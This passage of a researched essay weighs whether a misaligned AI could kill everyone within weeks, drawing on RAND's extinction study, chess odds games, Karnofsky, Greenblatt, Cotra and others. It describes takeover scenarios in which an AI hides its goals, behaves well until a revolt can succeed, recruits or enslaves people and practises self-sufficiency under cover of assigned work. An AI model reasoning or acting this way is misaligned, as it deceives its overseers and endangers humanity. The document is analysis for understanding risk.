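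This is a very strong argument that such machines are possible, but it gives much less support to the claim that an AI could build new ones at the first attempt, within weeks. Algae work because evolution had billions of years to discard the versions that failed. The supplement acknowledges that an early superhuman AI might not be able to build what physics allows, and that a first idea for a very new and complex design is almost certain to run into trouble somewhere. The supplement still guesses that a superintelligence would succeed, on the grounds that the problem is mostly one of thinking and that testing would probably not take very long. The experience with diamond counts against that guess, although no superintelligence has tried.

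The two sides come closest to agreement on what is possible. In a debate between the computational physicist and an opponent who took the danger more seriously, both gave a probability of about 95% or more that machines more impressive than bacteria could exist in some material. They disagreed about how long an AI would need to develop them. The physicist expected experiments to slow it down, because it would have to work at the pace of people in a laboratory or wait for people to build an automated one. His opponent replied that a million superintelligences with a whole nation to help them might build such a laboratory in a year or two. The opponent also gave a roughly 50% chance that they could develop powerful nanotechnology within a few years, though he admitted that he had more or less made the figure up. Even his estimates were in years and assumed a great deal of open human help.

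One commenter on *We will be around in 30 years* thinks that powerful nanotechnology is probably possible, but not "on the first try", because every important part, and every combination of parts, would need its own tests. Another reader noticed that this gives the AI the same problem that Yudkowsky sees for humans, who must get alignment right the first time. But an AI whose test fails in a laboratory can try again if nobody realises what the test was for, so the comparison is not exact.

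Once the first machine worked, the rest could be quick. According to the supplement, Drexler's machines would double in number every hour. If the first weighed about as much as a bacterium, sixty doublings would produce roughly a tonne of them in two and a half days. So if molecular machines ever killed everyone, the last stage could take days, even after decades of research.

### Plans that need no new science

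Yudkowsky and Soares say in the supplement that humanity would lose to a superintelligence even without a decisive invention like nanotechnology, and that the takeover story in their book deliberately avoids it. An AI might instead manipulate people, break into computers and use existing weapons. Most of the limits on experiments and computing do not apply to such a plan.

Examining the nanotechnology is of some use, although some readers saw little point in it because Yudkowsky had offered it only as an example. People who want to show that something is possible normally choose their clearest example. If that example turns out to be much harder than they thought, they should become at least slightly less confident in their conclusion, though they needn't give it up, because other routes may be easier.

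Plans that use existing means have a different problem, because humans control most of those means. This is the point of the sceptic's Go analogy in *Why I don’t believe in doom*. The sceptic gives twenty extra stones to AlphaZero rather than to a human. That is an enormous advantage, since traditional handicap games stop at nine. To find out how much skill can make up for a lack of material, we should look at games in which machines give people a head start.

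The best evidence comes from chess. Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program, and its developers have built versions that start without some of their pieces. Players usually count a pawn as one point, a knight or bishop as three, a rook as five and a queen as nine, so a full set is worth 39 points. The table compares three handicaps.

| Missing pieces | Leela's points | Human's points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
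| A rook | 34 | 39 | Leela beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, 9.5 to 4.5 |
| Leela's queen and the human's knight | 30 | 36 | Leela scored over 86% in 300 fast games against strong players |
| Both bishops and both knights | 27 | 39 | An amateur described how to beat it |

Nakamura had already lost a match in which Leela started without a knight. According to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, he expected the loss of a rook to make more of a difference, and the result surprised him. The second row comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026), which mentions that the program ran on home computers. Some Dutch club players, most of them stronger than the great majority of tournament players, laughed at the idea of a program that played without its queen, then lost their first three games against it.

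Programs have quickly become much better at odds games. *Fine-tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that the best earlier result for a program playing without a knight in official matches against grandmasters was three wins, eight draws and ten losses. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who has followed Leela closely, explains that playing the best moves matters much less in such games than keeping the position tense. Leela will even give up more pawns to give its opponent chances to go wrong. A human who is a rook ahead should win easily if she avoids mistakes, but Leela looks for positions in which people make them.

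These results are evidence against the assumption that a large material advantage makes humans safe, but they don't show that skill can overcome any disadvantage. Without a rook, Leela still has 87% of its opponent's material, and an AGI may start with far less. The amateur who beat Leela when it played without bishops and knights did so by exchanging pieces until Leela had very few possible moves left, then checking each one. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which collects results for handicaps of up to a queen and two rooks, warns that its figures probably overstate Leela's strength.

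Leela had two other advantages in these matches. Most of the games were fast, and people make more mistakes when they have only a few seconds for each move. With an hour each, a grandmaster who is a rook ahead should do far better. An AI that attacked suddenly would also give people little time to think, but one that had to prepare for years would give them much more. Leela has also had a lot of practice. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* credits much of its improvement to versions trained for one particular handicap. An AI planning to defeat humanity could rehearse in simulations, but these would be only as good as its model of how eight billion people behave, and it couldn't learn from a million real attempts.

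In other ways the chess comparison makes humanity's position look better than it is. Nakamura knew he was playing a match, while people might not realise that an AI was working against them. A chess program also can't persuade its opponent's pieces to change sides, but an AI could earn money, hire people and take over computers, so its initial disadvantage need not last until the attack.

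## Killing everyone compared with killing most people

Even an AI that overcame every obstacle in the last section might not cause extinction, because a weapon that kills almost everyone still leaves many people alive. The numbers of survivors below assume a world population of about 8.3 billion.

| Share of humanity killed | People left alive |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 million |
| 99% | 83 million |
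| 99.99% | 830,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,300 |

A few thousand people could eventually revive the species, according to Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. To leave fewer than 5,000, a catastrophe would have to kill more than 99.99994% of humanity. The worst diseases in history killed a far smaller share. ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 research review, *Extinction of the human species*, reports that the 1918 influenza killed 1 to 5% of the world's population, and that European diseases killed about 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas. A disease that killed 90% of the world's population today would leave 830 million survivors.

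It also matters where the survivors are. If 8,300 people survived at random, there would be one for every million people alive today, and most of them would never find each other. The same number on one fertile island would have a much better chance of surviving. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that a catastrophe could cause extinction by leaving the last people unable to support themselves or have children. But those people might live for decades, so this kind of extinction would not happen within weeks.

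### The RAND study

Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who wrote the Scientific American article, worked with an engineer and a mathematician on RAND's search for a route to extinction. Their report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, came out in May 2025. They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

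The table gives their verdicts, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). The times in the last column are rough estimates based on how each threat kills.

| Threat | RAND's verdict | How long the deaths would take |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | Hours for the explosions, months to years for the famine |
| Pathogens | Unclear whether extinction is likely, but possible | Probably months for most people, longer for isolated groups |
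| Geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate) | A true threat of extinction, but AI's part in it is unclear | Years or decades |

The quickest of the three would leave the most survivors, and the one most certain to leave nobody would be the slowest.

### Nuclear war and famine

RAND found that AI could not cause nuclear weapons to be used "at present", because of the safeguards around them. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end* reports that RAND said this could change if governments give AI a role in launch decisions or if AI gains unauthorised access to the weapons.

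Vermeer also argues that even if safeguards failed and an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, some people would probably survive. The explosions could not hit everyone directly, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

Most deaths in a nuclear war would come from hunger. In a *nuclear winter*, smoke from burning cities rises high into the atmosphere and blocks sunlight, so harvests fail. The 1983 study that started the debate predicted months of cold, according to Johns Hopkins APL (2024). ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a loss of sunlight lasting years, and cites one team's estimate that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people, and one between Russia and the United States more than five billion. Another team expects less soot and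 milder effects. Walsh suggests in CNA that today's nuclear weapons might kill half of humanity.

Five billion deaths would leave over three billion people alive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* predicts a much worse outcome, in which most humans and large animals would starve in a mass extinction like that of the dinosaurs. The deaths of most humans would still leave some alive. Ladish (2023), in *Nuclear War Is Unlikely To Cause Human Extinction*, expects some populations to survive even the most severe nuclear winter, partly because people cope with temperature changes better than most other mammals.

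These writers disagree about how many billions would die, but on all of their accounts a famine couldn't kill everyone within weeks, because people have stored food to eat after a harvest fails.

### Disease and isolated communities

The RAND team took pathogens more seriously. They thought an attack with more than one pathogen could probably be almost 100% lethal, and that an AI could help spread the pathogens around the world quickly. According to Gulf News, the team still pictured humans overseeing and carrying out the attack.

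Walsh is less worried because viruses that spread easily are typically less deadly, which he calls a rule of biology. Very deadly viruses tend to kill people before they can infect many others. Covid-19 spread almost everywhere and killed less than 1% of humanity.

The rule has exceptions, because a disease that kills slowly can spread widely and still kill nearly everyone it infects. Untreated HIV kills almost everyone who has it, but usually after about ten years, and it has reached every permanently inhabited continent. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a "stealth" scenario in which a disease with no early symptoms spreads to most of humanity before anyone reacts. The rule also describes natural diseases, whereas someone who released a disease in many places would depend less on patients to spread it.

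However, a disease that gets around the rule by killing slowly can't also kill everyone within weeks of its release. The deaths might seem sudden to people who didn't know they were infected, but the attack would have begun long before. Even a fast disease needs time to spread. An outbreak that began with one person and doubled every three days would need 33 doublings, or about 14 weeks, to reach 8.3 billion people. Real outbreaks slow down before then, because healthy people stay at home and infected people meet fewer others who can still catch the disease. Releasing the disease in many places would save some of those weeks, but it would not help the disease reach people who had already cut themselves off.

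Vermeer sees those people as the main obstacle, since he thinks some communities would inevitably isolate themselves. In the milder case of Covid-19, Tuvalu, a Pacific country of about 11,000 people, had no recorded case until 2022, more than two years into the pandemic. Its population is above Vermeer's minimum, but it relied on ships for much of its food and fuel, which a community that had to last for years would need to produce itself.

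### Heating the planet

RAND did not think ordinary climate change would cause extinction, even if AI made it worse, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases would leave nowhere on Earth for humans to live.

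Isolation would not protect people from this, so the report calls it a "true extinction threat" that might refute the team's hypothesis. It is also by far the slowest of the three. The world produces a little over 400 million tonnes of plastic a year. To make 300 million tonnes of gas in four weeks, an AI would need hidden factories that worked about nine times as fast as the whole plastics industry. The planet would then take years to heat up, because the oceans warm slowly.

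### What the AI would need

Vermeer's team lists four things that an AI would need in order to kill everyone:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missiles or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it is doing
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

They concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. They also thought somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

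The weakest item is the objective. A company that drains a marsh to build a car park can kill the frogs there without intending to. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes an AI that changes the Earth's environment on a large scale for its own purposes and causes human extinction because it is indifferent to whether people survive. RAND argues that nobody could heat the planet enough by accident, because the work would have to be hidden from people who would stop it. That argument is good while people can still stop the work, but an AI that had already taken control would not need to hide it.

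### Attacks on the survivors

Like the commenter with the fourteen-step plan, the RAND team thought that an AI would need follow-up attacks, and these greatly change the arithmetic.

Imagine that 500 communities have isolated themselves, and that each has only a 1% chance of surviving an attack. If their chances are independent, the chance that all of them die is

0.99^500 ≈ 0.7%

This is the many-steps argument at its strongest, because every one of the 500 attacks has to succeed. But suppose the AI attacks the survivors a second time with the same odds. Each community's chance of surviving both attacks is 0.01%, and the chance that all 500 die is

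0.9999^500 ≈ 95%

A community that survives because the AI can't find or reach it would probably survive the second attack for the same reason, so 95% is too high. The 0.7% may be too low, since a weapon that works against one island will probably work against the next. In any case, follow-up attacks take time, and the AI would have to carry them out after most of the people who ran its power stations had died.

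An AI might also combine several methods, as RAND says a capable attacker might well do. RAND adds that a disease would not need to remain more than 99% lethal if nuclear weapons struck the places where people survived, and that a small surviving population would be more exposed to the next natural disaster. ÓhÉigeartaigh agrees that a disease may most plausibly lead to extinction in combination with other causes.

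Combining two catastrophes leaves more people than one might expect. If a famine killed 60% of humanity and a disease then killed 99% of the rest, the number of survivors would be

8.3 billion × 0.4 × 0.01 ≈ 33 million

Hungry people are more likely to die of disease, which would lower the number of survivors. But a farming valley might escape both catastrophes because it is remote.

RAND's three cases also leave out technologies that might reach isolated people. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work on *mirror bacteria*, synthetic organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, they feared that such organisms could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Even a community that avoided all outsiders might then lose its crops. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and an infection of this kind would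 probably take far longer than weeks to reach every continent.

Yudkowsky's tiny machines are meant to solve the problem of reaching everyone, because they would already be inside people's bodies before anyone could flee to an island. For everyone to die within weeks of the first death, a weapon would need something like this ability to reach people before the killing starts. None of RAND's three threats has it, and for the reasons given in the last section, building such machines seems likely to take much longer than weeks.

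### Control without killing

A month after RAND's report, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, published a rebuttal called *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objects that RAND gave no reason why a future AI should limit itself to three methods. It also argues that an AI would not need to kill everyone to take over. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. By the rebuttal's count, the Germans gained control by killing about 0.01% of the population.

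That percentage is too low, since it counts only the bombing. The Dutch had already been fighting an invading army for five days, and that army was there to occupy the country. An AI that could bomb one city but had no army might not get the same result. But the general point is sound, because conquerors seldom need to kill more than a small part of the population.

The rebuttal then says that an AI in control could cause extinction by any means and "over any timespan". Readers complained that it gave no concrete example and that it answered a question about extinction with an argument about control. The Observatory's side replied that an AI in control could order some people to kill others, and would have billions of years to finish. This makes eventual extinction more plausible, but it means giving up the claim that extinction would be quick. On this account, only the takeover could happen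 within days.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, is the best-known case that AI could take over without being superintelligent. He uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing all of us, and leaves aside whether AI systems would want to do this.

His argument starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 calculations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations a second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a total of

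10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

Its owner could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is over 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more cheaply, so their number might reach billions.

The number of copies depends heavily on the assumptions. If each copy needed ten times as much computing, there would be 30 million of them, which is still a very large workforce. The AI systems would have no bodies of their own, but Karnofsky expects them to recruit human allies, control robots and acquire property where nobody could shut them down. He also argues that relying on rival AI systems to keep each other in check won't help if the systems cooperate against us.

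This argument fills a gap in the case for danger, because even an AGI no better than a good chemist could run as many millions of copies. Karnofsky's scenario unfolds slowly, however. His AI systems mostly behave well while their numbers grow, like people who hate their government but wait until a revolution can succeed. He expects some warning signs but doubts that we would act on them in time, since people can go from peace to open revolt very quickly. The revolt is the only part of his scenario that might happen within weeks, and it could end with humans in captivity.

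### What an AI would do with the people it defeated

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, assumes that misaligned AI systems have seized effectively all power and asks how many people would die. He guesses about half of everyone alive, on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

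| Cause of death | Share of people killed, on average | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | About 30% | 15% |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | About 25%, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% |
| A wish to kill people or change them beyond recognition | A small share | 4% |

Industrial expansion means that the AI systems build so many factories and power plants that the Earth becomes uninhabitable, for instance because the oceans boil. Greenblatt thinks everyone would die if the systems cared nothing for people and had no other reason to keep them alive. But he estimates that protecting people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually use. Even a very slight preference for keeping humans alive might therefore be enough to save them.

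He thinks there is an 85% chance of at least a slight motive. The AI might have picked it up in training, or others who care about humans, such as aliens it meets later, might pay it to keep us alive. A slight motive could still fail if the AI was in a great hurry, if rival AI systems were racing each other, or if it never got round to such a minor task. After allowing for the chance that the motive is stronger, he puts the risk of failure at about 15%. The chance that people are protected is then

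0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 72%

One commenter accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance that the AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. Replacing 85% with 15% lowers the chance of protection to about 13%. The estimate therefore depends partly on a guess about aliens, but mostly on a guess about the motives of an AI that nobody has built.

Greenblatt's 25% estimate for extinction covers anything that kills everyone within 300 years of the takeover, so most of it has little bearing on whether everyone could die within weeks. Deaths during the takeover itself are the most likely to come quickly, and he puts the chance of extinction at that stage at only 5%. Killing fewer people might even help an AI that still needed human allies.

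He also expects a weaker AI to kill a larger share of people, because it would find it harder to gain or keep power without doing so. An early AGI might therefore have the strongest reasons to kill on a huge scale but be the least able to kill everyone.

### Survivors without power

If Greenblatt is right, a takeover would kill about four billion people on average, and most takeovers would leave somebody alive. This doesn't reassure him much, since the survivors would have lost control over their future. Karnofsky likewise expects a world run entirely according to the goals of an AI that might not value beauty or avoiding suffering.

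Many people who study these risks use a definition that treats such a world as comparable to extinction. An *existential risk*, in the definition ÓhÉigeartaigh quotes, threatens either the extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Ten thousand people living comfortably in a reserve, but never able to leave or change how they live, would meet the second condition. The taxonomy by Critch and Tsimerman uses a different cutoff and would include a disaster with 830,000 survivors, which RAND would not call extinction.

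Some people would find the reserve much better than extinction, especially if they or their children were in it. But Vermeer's survivors are hopeful because, after a plague or a nuclear war, a few thousand people might have the planet to themselves and many generations to recover. After a takeover, survivors would share the planet with the AGI that had killed the others, and could rebuild only if it let them or stopped working.

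## An AI's dependence on people, power and factories

An AI that killed everyone might soon stop working, because people run the power stations and factories it depends on. AI Impacts made this argument in a blog post about Yudkowsky's "same second" picture, adding that both sides can lose a conflict and that killing all humans would be "suicide" for an AI that still depended on them. Such an AI would lack *self-sufficiency*, the ability to run and replace its power supply, chips and machines without people. RAND's list of requirements also included self-sufficiency.

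### What would fail first

Electricity would be the most urgent problem. Gas and coal plants need fuel deliveries, and operators have to keep supply in balance with demand. If everybody died at once, much of the grid would probably fail within days. Large data centres have diesel generators, but usually only enough fuel for a few days. Some dams and solar farms might keep producing for much longer, but nobody would repair power lines brought down by storms.

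The computers also have to stay cool. A server with eight AI chips draws about 12 kilowatts, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, about as much as six electric heaters give off. If the pumps and fans stopped, the chips would soon have to shut down. Binder estimates that the building, cooling, power equipment and networking add about 60% to the price of a server, and all of these wear out too.

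AI Impacts estimates that the chips last about five to seven years. To replace them, someone has to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch circuits into the wafers with extremely complicated machines. Only a few companies, spread around the world, can do each step. Much of what their engineers know is unwritten, and they pass it on by working with apprentices, so other organisations have found it hard to copy.

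In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra of METR, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. An AI that had killed everyone would be in a worse position because it would have lost every other industry as well, though it might learn faster than we would.

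Nobody has counted the people on whom today's AI systems depend. Cotra guesses that there are tens of millions of them.

### Lasting for weeks, for years or indefinitely

Cotra set a high standard for self-sufficiency in a January 2026 post. If every human suddenly died, the AI systems would have to be able to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely. An AI could survive for a while with much less.

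| How long the AI could last | What it would need |
|---|---|
| Weeks | Computers with their own power, from batteries, generators or solar panels |
| Years | Spare chips and parts, and robots that can repair the equipment and each other |
| Indefinitely, and in growing numbers | Mines, power stations, chip factories and robot factories that run without people |

An AI only has to keep running for weeks to carry out a quick attack. If it also has goals for the distant future, it must eventually be able to replace everything it uses, but not by the day it attacks. It could rely on spare parts while it built its first chip factory, provided the parts outlasted the construction. So before attacking, an AI that wanted to survive would need the means to run for years afterwards and good reason to think it could work out how to replace everything in time.

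AI Impacts doubts that an AI could have good reason to think it could manage without people unless it had tested every step. Otherwise it would be risking its future on skills it had never used. Even robots with hands as good as ours wouldn't remove the risk, since most people can't do the jobs involved without training. The tests would also be hard to hide, because people would be much more likely to notice an AI making its own chips or running its own grid than one lying about its goals.

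One commenter on the post agreed that an AI would need people for some time after it began to seek power, but thought the post exaggerated the difficulties. In the commenter's view, the writer had not tried to solve them from the AI's side and so had missed some obvious ways to reduce them.

### Living off what is left

In 2022, readers of *Why I don't believe in doom* had suggested several ways an AI might keep running. One thought that a house with a computer and solar panels might be enough. A roof with 8 kilowatts of panels produces about 1.2 kilowatts on average over day and night, a tenth of what Binder's server needs. He uses an estimate that one server could do the thinking of about 30 people, so one house could power the thinking of about three. The plausible range for that estimate spans a factor of 10,000. There are millions of such houses, so with enough batteries to last the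 night, an AI could survive the loss of the grid in a much reduced form.

The chips might also last longer than AI Impacts suggests. After killing everyone, the AI would have far more chips than it could power. If each chip lasts six years in use and the AI runs only one in ten at a time, the supply would last 60 years, assuming that unused chips don't deteriorate.

An AI in this position could think for decades, but it would still need a way to do physical work. The reader who proposed the house agreed, and considered manufacturing the harder problem because the AI would have to work its way up from almost nothing to complex products. Another reader thought industry was so far from automated that the AGI in the fourteen-step plan could do nothing at the end except shut down when the power ran out.

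The plan's author disagreed, arguing that the AGI could collect generators, petrol from parked cars and home batteries. Many factories are already partly automated, and they would contain unfinished machines that needed only a few more screws. The AGI would need to assemble only one strong, dexterous robot, which could build others and eventually repair the grid.

Whether one robot is enough depends on how long it lasts. Suppose that a robot works for *L* weeks before it wears out, and that building another takes *W* weeks of robot labour, including all the mining and the making of parts. In its lifetime, each robot can then build

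L / W successors

A robot that lasts 100 weeks and takes 50 weeks to replace (*W* = 50) leaves two successors, so the population grows. If it lasts only one week, it leaves a fiftieth of a successor and the population dies out. Abandoned motors and chips would help a great deal at first, because most of the work of making them is already done. If these parts reduced *W* to half a week, a robot that lasts one week would leave two successors. But *W* would rise again as the AI used up the parts, and the robots would have to become durable before that happened.

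### Keeping some people alive

An AI could avoid this problem by keeping some people alive at first. A reader of the same post imagined a planet where nanotechnology and biotechnology are impossible. An AI there could kill some of the people, enslave the rest to build factories that make robots, and kill them too once the robots could do their work. Another reader thought the servitude might last anywhere from ten to 100,000 years.

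AI Impacts replies that the AI would need the cooperation of everyone with the relevant skills, which is much harder than persuading a few people it had chosen. Cotra suggests that the AI might not need their skills, because it could give unskilled workers cameras and earpieces and tell them what to do. Lee agrees that this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has a similar idea, which his interviewer, Rodriguez, describes as superintelligences coaching untrained builders through their phones until there are enough robots.

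Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people an AI would need. Cotra thinks a few thousand might eventually be enough, with millions of robots to do the rest. Lee expects tens of millions, because the jobs that robots can't finish are scattered across the world and people would have to be on site to do them, for example at a copper mine in Chile.

Even 50 million workers would be only 0.6% of humanity, so in principle an AI could kill more than 99% of people and keep its workforce. But it would have to choose who survived, and a disease or famine can't spare people according to their jobs. The workers would also need food, medicine and transport, which many other people would have to provide. The AI would have to put off killing everyone until it no longer needed any of these people.

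### The robots that exist

The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. At that rate, the number doubles every eight years.

Most of these robots are mechanical arms. Of the new ones, 59% move things or load and unload other machines, and 16% weld or solder, according to Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*. An AI that controlled them could keep a car factory running until the parts ran out, but a welding arm can't leave the building to repair a power line.

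Humanoid robots, which have arms and usually legs, could do more kinds of work, but there are far fewer of them. Mreža's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica* gives a count of 16,000 installed in 2025, from the firm Counterpoint Research. Estimates for the first half of 2026 vary:

- about 19,100 worldwide, more than three times as many as a year earlier, according to the research firm Smart Analytics Global, as WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) reported
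- over 22,000 worldwide, the Counterpoint figure in The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026)
- over 40,000 from China alone, a claim by the head of a Chinese industry body that appears in 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*

The differences may arise partly because companies don't agree on what counts as a humanoid. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree complains that its rival Agibot counts robots on wheels, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026).

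Few of these robots do the work an AI would need. In Counterpoint's figures, which El Diario Web also reports, about a third were for entertainment and another 27% for research and producing data to train other robots. Only 12.8%, or about 2,800 machines, were for manufacturing. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%, but "commercial" might include robots that greet visitors at trade fairs. Carmakers testing humanoids usually have fewer than ten, according to Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*, a Bulgarian news report.

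Experts disagree about what holds robots back. Lee thinks their hands and sense of touch are much worse than ours, and that they break down too often. A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut. Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies. Binder agrees with her in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so a simple machine can do skilled work if something intelligent controls it. The latest AI-controlled robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

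If Cotra and Binder are right, a superintelligence could get much more out of today's robots than their makers can. But better control won't stop motors from wearing out, and 40,000 robots can't do the work of tens of millions of people. Smart Analytics Global expects shipments of about 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and half a million by 2030, a doubling every 16 months. At that rate, shipments would pass ten million a year in about 2036.

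### How fast robots could build more robots

Growth could be much faster once robots make robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, considers how quickly robots could pay for themselves. If the owner of a robot spends its earnings on a second one, the number of robots doubles each time they earn back their price. With Binder's figures, a robot that costs $30,000 and replaces a worker on $30 an hour, day and night, takes

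$30,000 / $30 = 1,000 hours ≈ 6 weeks

Forethought concludes that the number of robots might double in a matter of months, and that growth could be faster still if outside investors also put in money. It also notes that fruit flies can double their numbers within days, and that industry might grow at a similar speed if robots could copy themselves as fast. Forethought does not confidently predict this, because industrial expansion can require planning permission.

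Six weeks' earnings can buy a robot only if one is available, and making more robots requires more mines, power stations and factories. Binder accounts for this using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculates that a fully automated economy would double about once a year if it reinvested everything it produced, even with today's methods. The present economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of its output and there would be no workers for extra factories. Later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder allows for cheaper and faster production methods, which reduce the doubling time to between four and eight months.

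The next table shows how much the doubling time matters. Growing from a million robots to a billion takes ten doublings, because 2^10 is 1,024.

| Time to double | Time from a million robots to a billion |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 months |
| 4 months | 3 years and 4 months |
| 1 year | 10 years |
| 8 years (the rate for industrial robots in 2025) | 80 years |

If the AI began with a thousand robots instead of a million, it would need ten more doublings, which would add ten months in the first row and ten years in the third.

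Binder's yearly doubling applies to an economy that is already automated, and he stresses that the robots and factories it needs don't exist yet. If AGI arrived today, he estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again, while the number of robots would rise from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. Even these estimates assume that investors spend heavily, ordinary industry keeps running and people help. He thinks more people might work in factories during the boom than before it. An AI that had just killed everyone would have none of this support. It would save whatever people now consume, but most factories would be idle, so its first doubling would probably take longer than in Binder's model.

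### The earliest date for an attack

Cotra thinks AI might be self-sufficient within five years, and more likely than not within ten, by 2036. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance of this within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. Simpler machines have taken longer than he expected. Six years ago he wrote that small delivery robots, which already worked well, seemed about to appear everywhere, and they still haven't.

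Cotra's forecast is shorter partly because she expects companies to do most of the automating themselves. They already want more chips than the factories can make, so they have good reason to automate the factories and to train AI systems on what the workers know. This also weakens AI Impacts' point about detection. If chip companies are openly replacing their staff with robots, an AI can practise making chips as part of its assigned work without arousing suspicion.

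On either forecast, an AGI created in 2027 that wanted to survive would have to put off killing everyone for years. But the wait would be shorter for an AGI created later, when more of the economy was automated. If people had automated their mines, power stations and chip factories by 2045, and the first misaligned superintelligence appeared in 2046, it could kill everyone within weeks and carry on without us. AI's dependence on people therefore protects them best if powerful AI arrives early, before robots can run the economy.

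Cotra also mentions a possible shortcut in which a superintelligence develops tiny self-copying machines instead of relying on humanoid robots. Developing these machines would require slow experiments, as any new molecular technology does. She warns that an AI could take over while still relying on people for physical work, so lack of self-sufficiency delays extinction more than takeover.

The argument doesn't apply to an AI that is indifferent to its survival. AI Impacts answers that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seek power and kill everyone, but admits that some humans kill others and then themselves. An AI might also destroy itself by mistake, if it overestimated its ability to manage without people. In either case, it would have to find and kill the last survivors before its electricity ran out.

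## How fast AI would improve: slow and fast take-off

The first AGI could kill everyone within weeks only if its take-off were fast. People have disagreed for nearly twenty years about how likely a fast take-off is. They used to argue mainly from analogies, but AI companies now use AI in their own research and have begun to publish figures on how much it helps.

### What counts as slow

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified take-offs by how long they last. AI Impacts gives his categories as minutes to days for a fast take-off, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. A three-week take-off would fall between fast and moderate.

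It is often unclear when a take-off begins and ends. Tom Davidson tried to settle this in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He defined take-off as the period from when AI could readily do 20% of intellectual work, weighted by its economic value in 2020, to when it could do all of it. His median estimate of its length was about three years.

Paul Christiano measures take-off speed by economic growth. He calls a take-off slow if there is a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles. If output doubled between 2030 and 2034 and doubled again during 2035, the take-off would be slow. If the economy grew at its usual pace until the end of 2034 and then doubled within a year, it would be fast.

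Even a slow take-off would bring faster growth than any in economic history. To double in four years, the world economy would have to grow by 19% a year. During its fastest long boom so far, from 1950 to 1973, it grew by just under 5% a year, a rate at which doubling takes more than 14 years.

A take-off that is slow by this test could still seem very sudden. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, describes a scenario in which AI can do any work that people do and its output triples every year. In the table, people produce 100 units every year.

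| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

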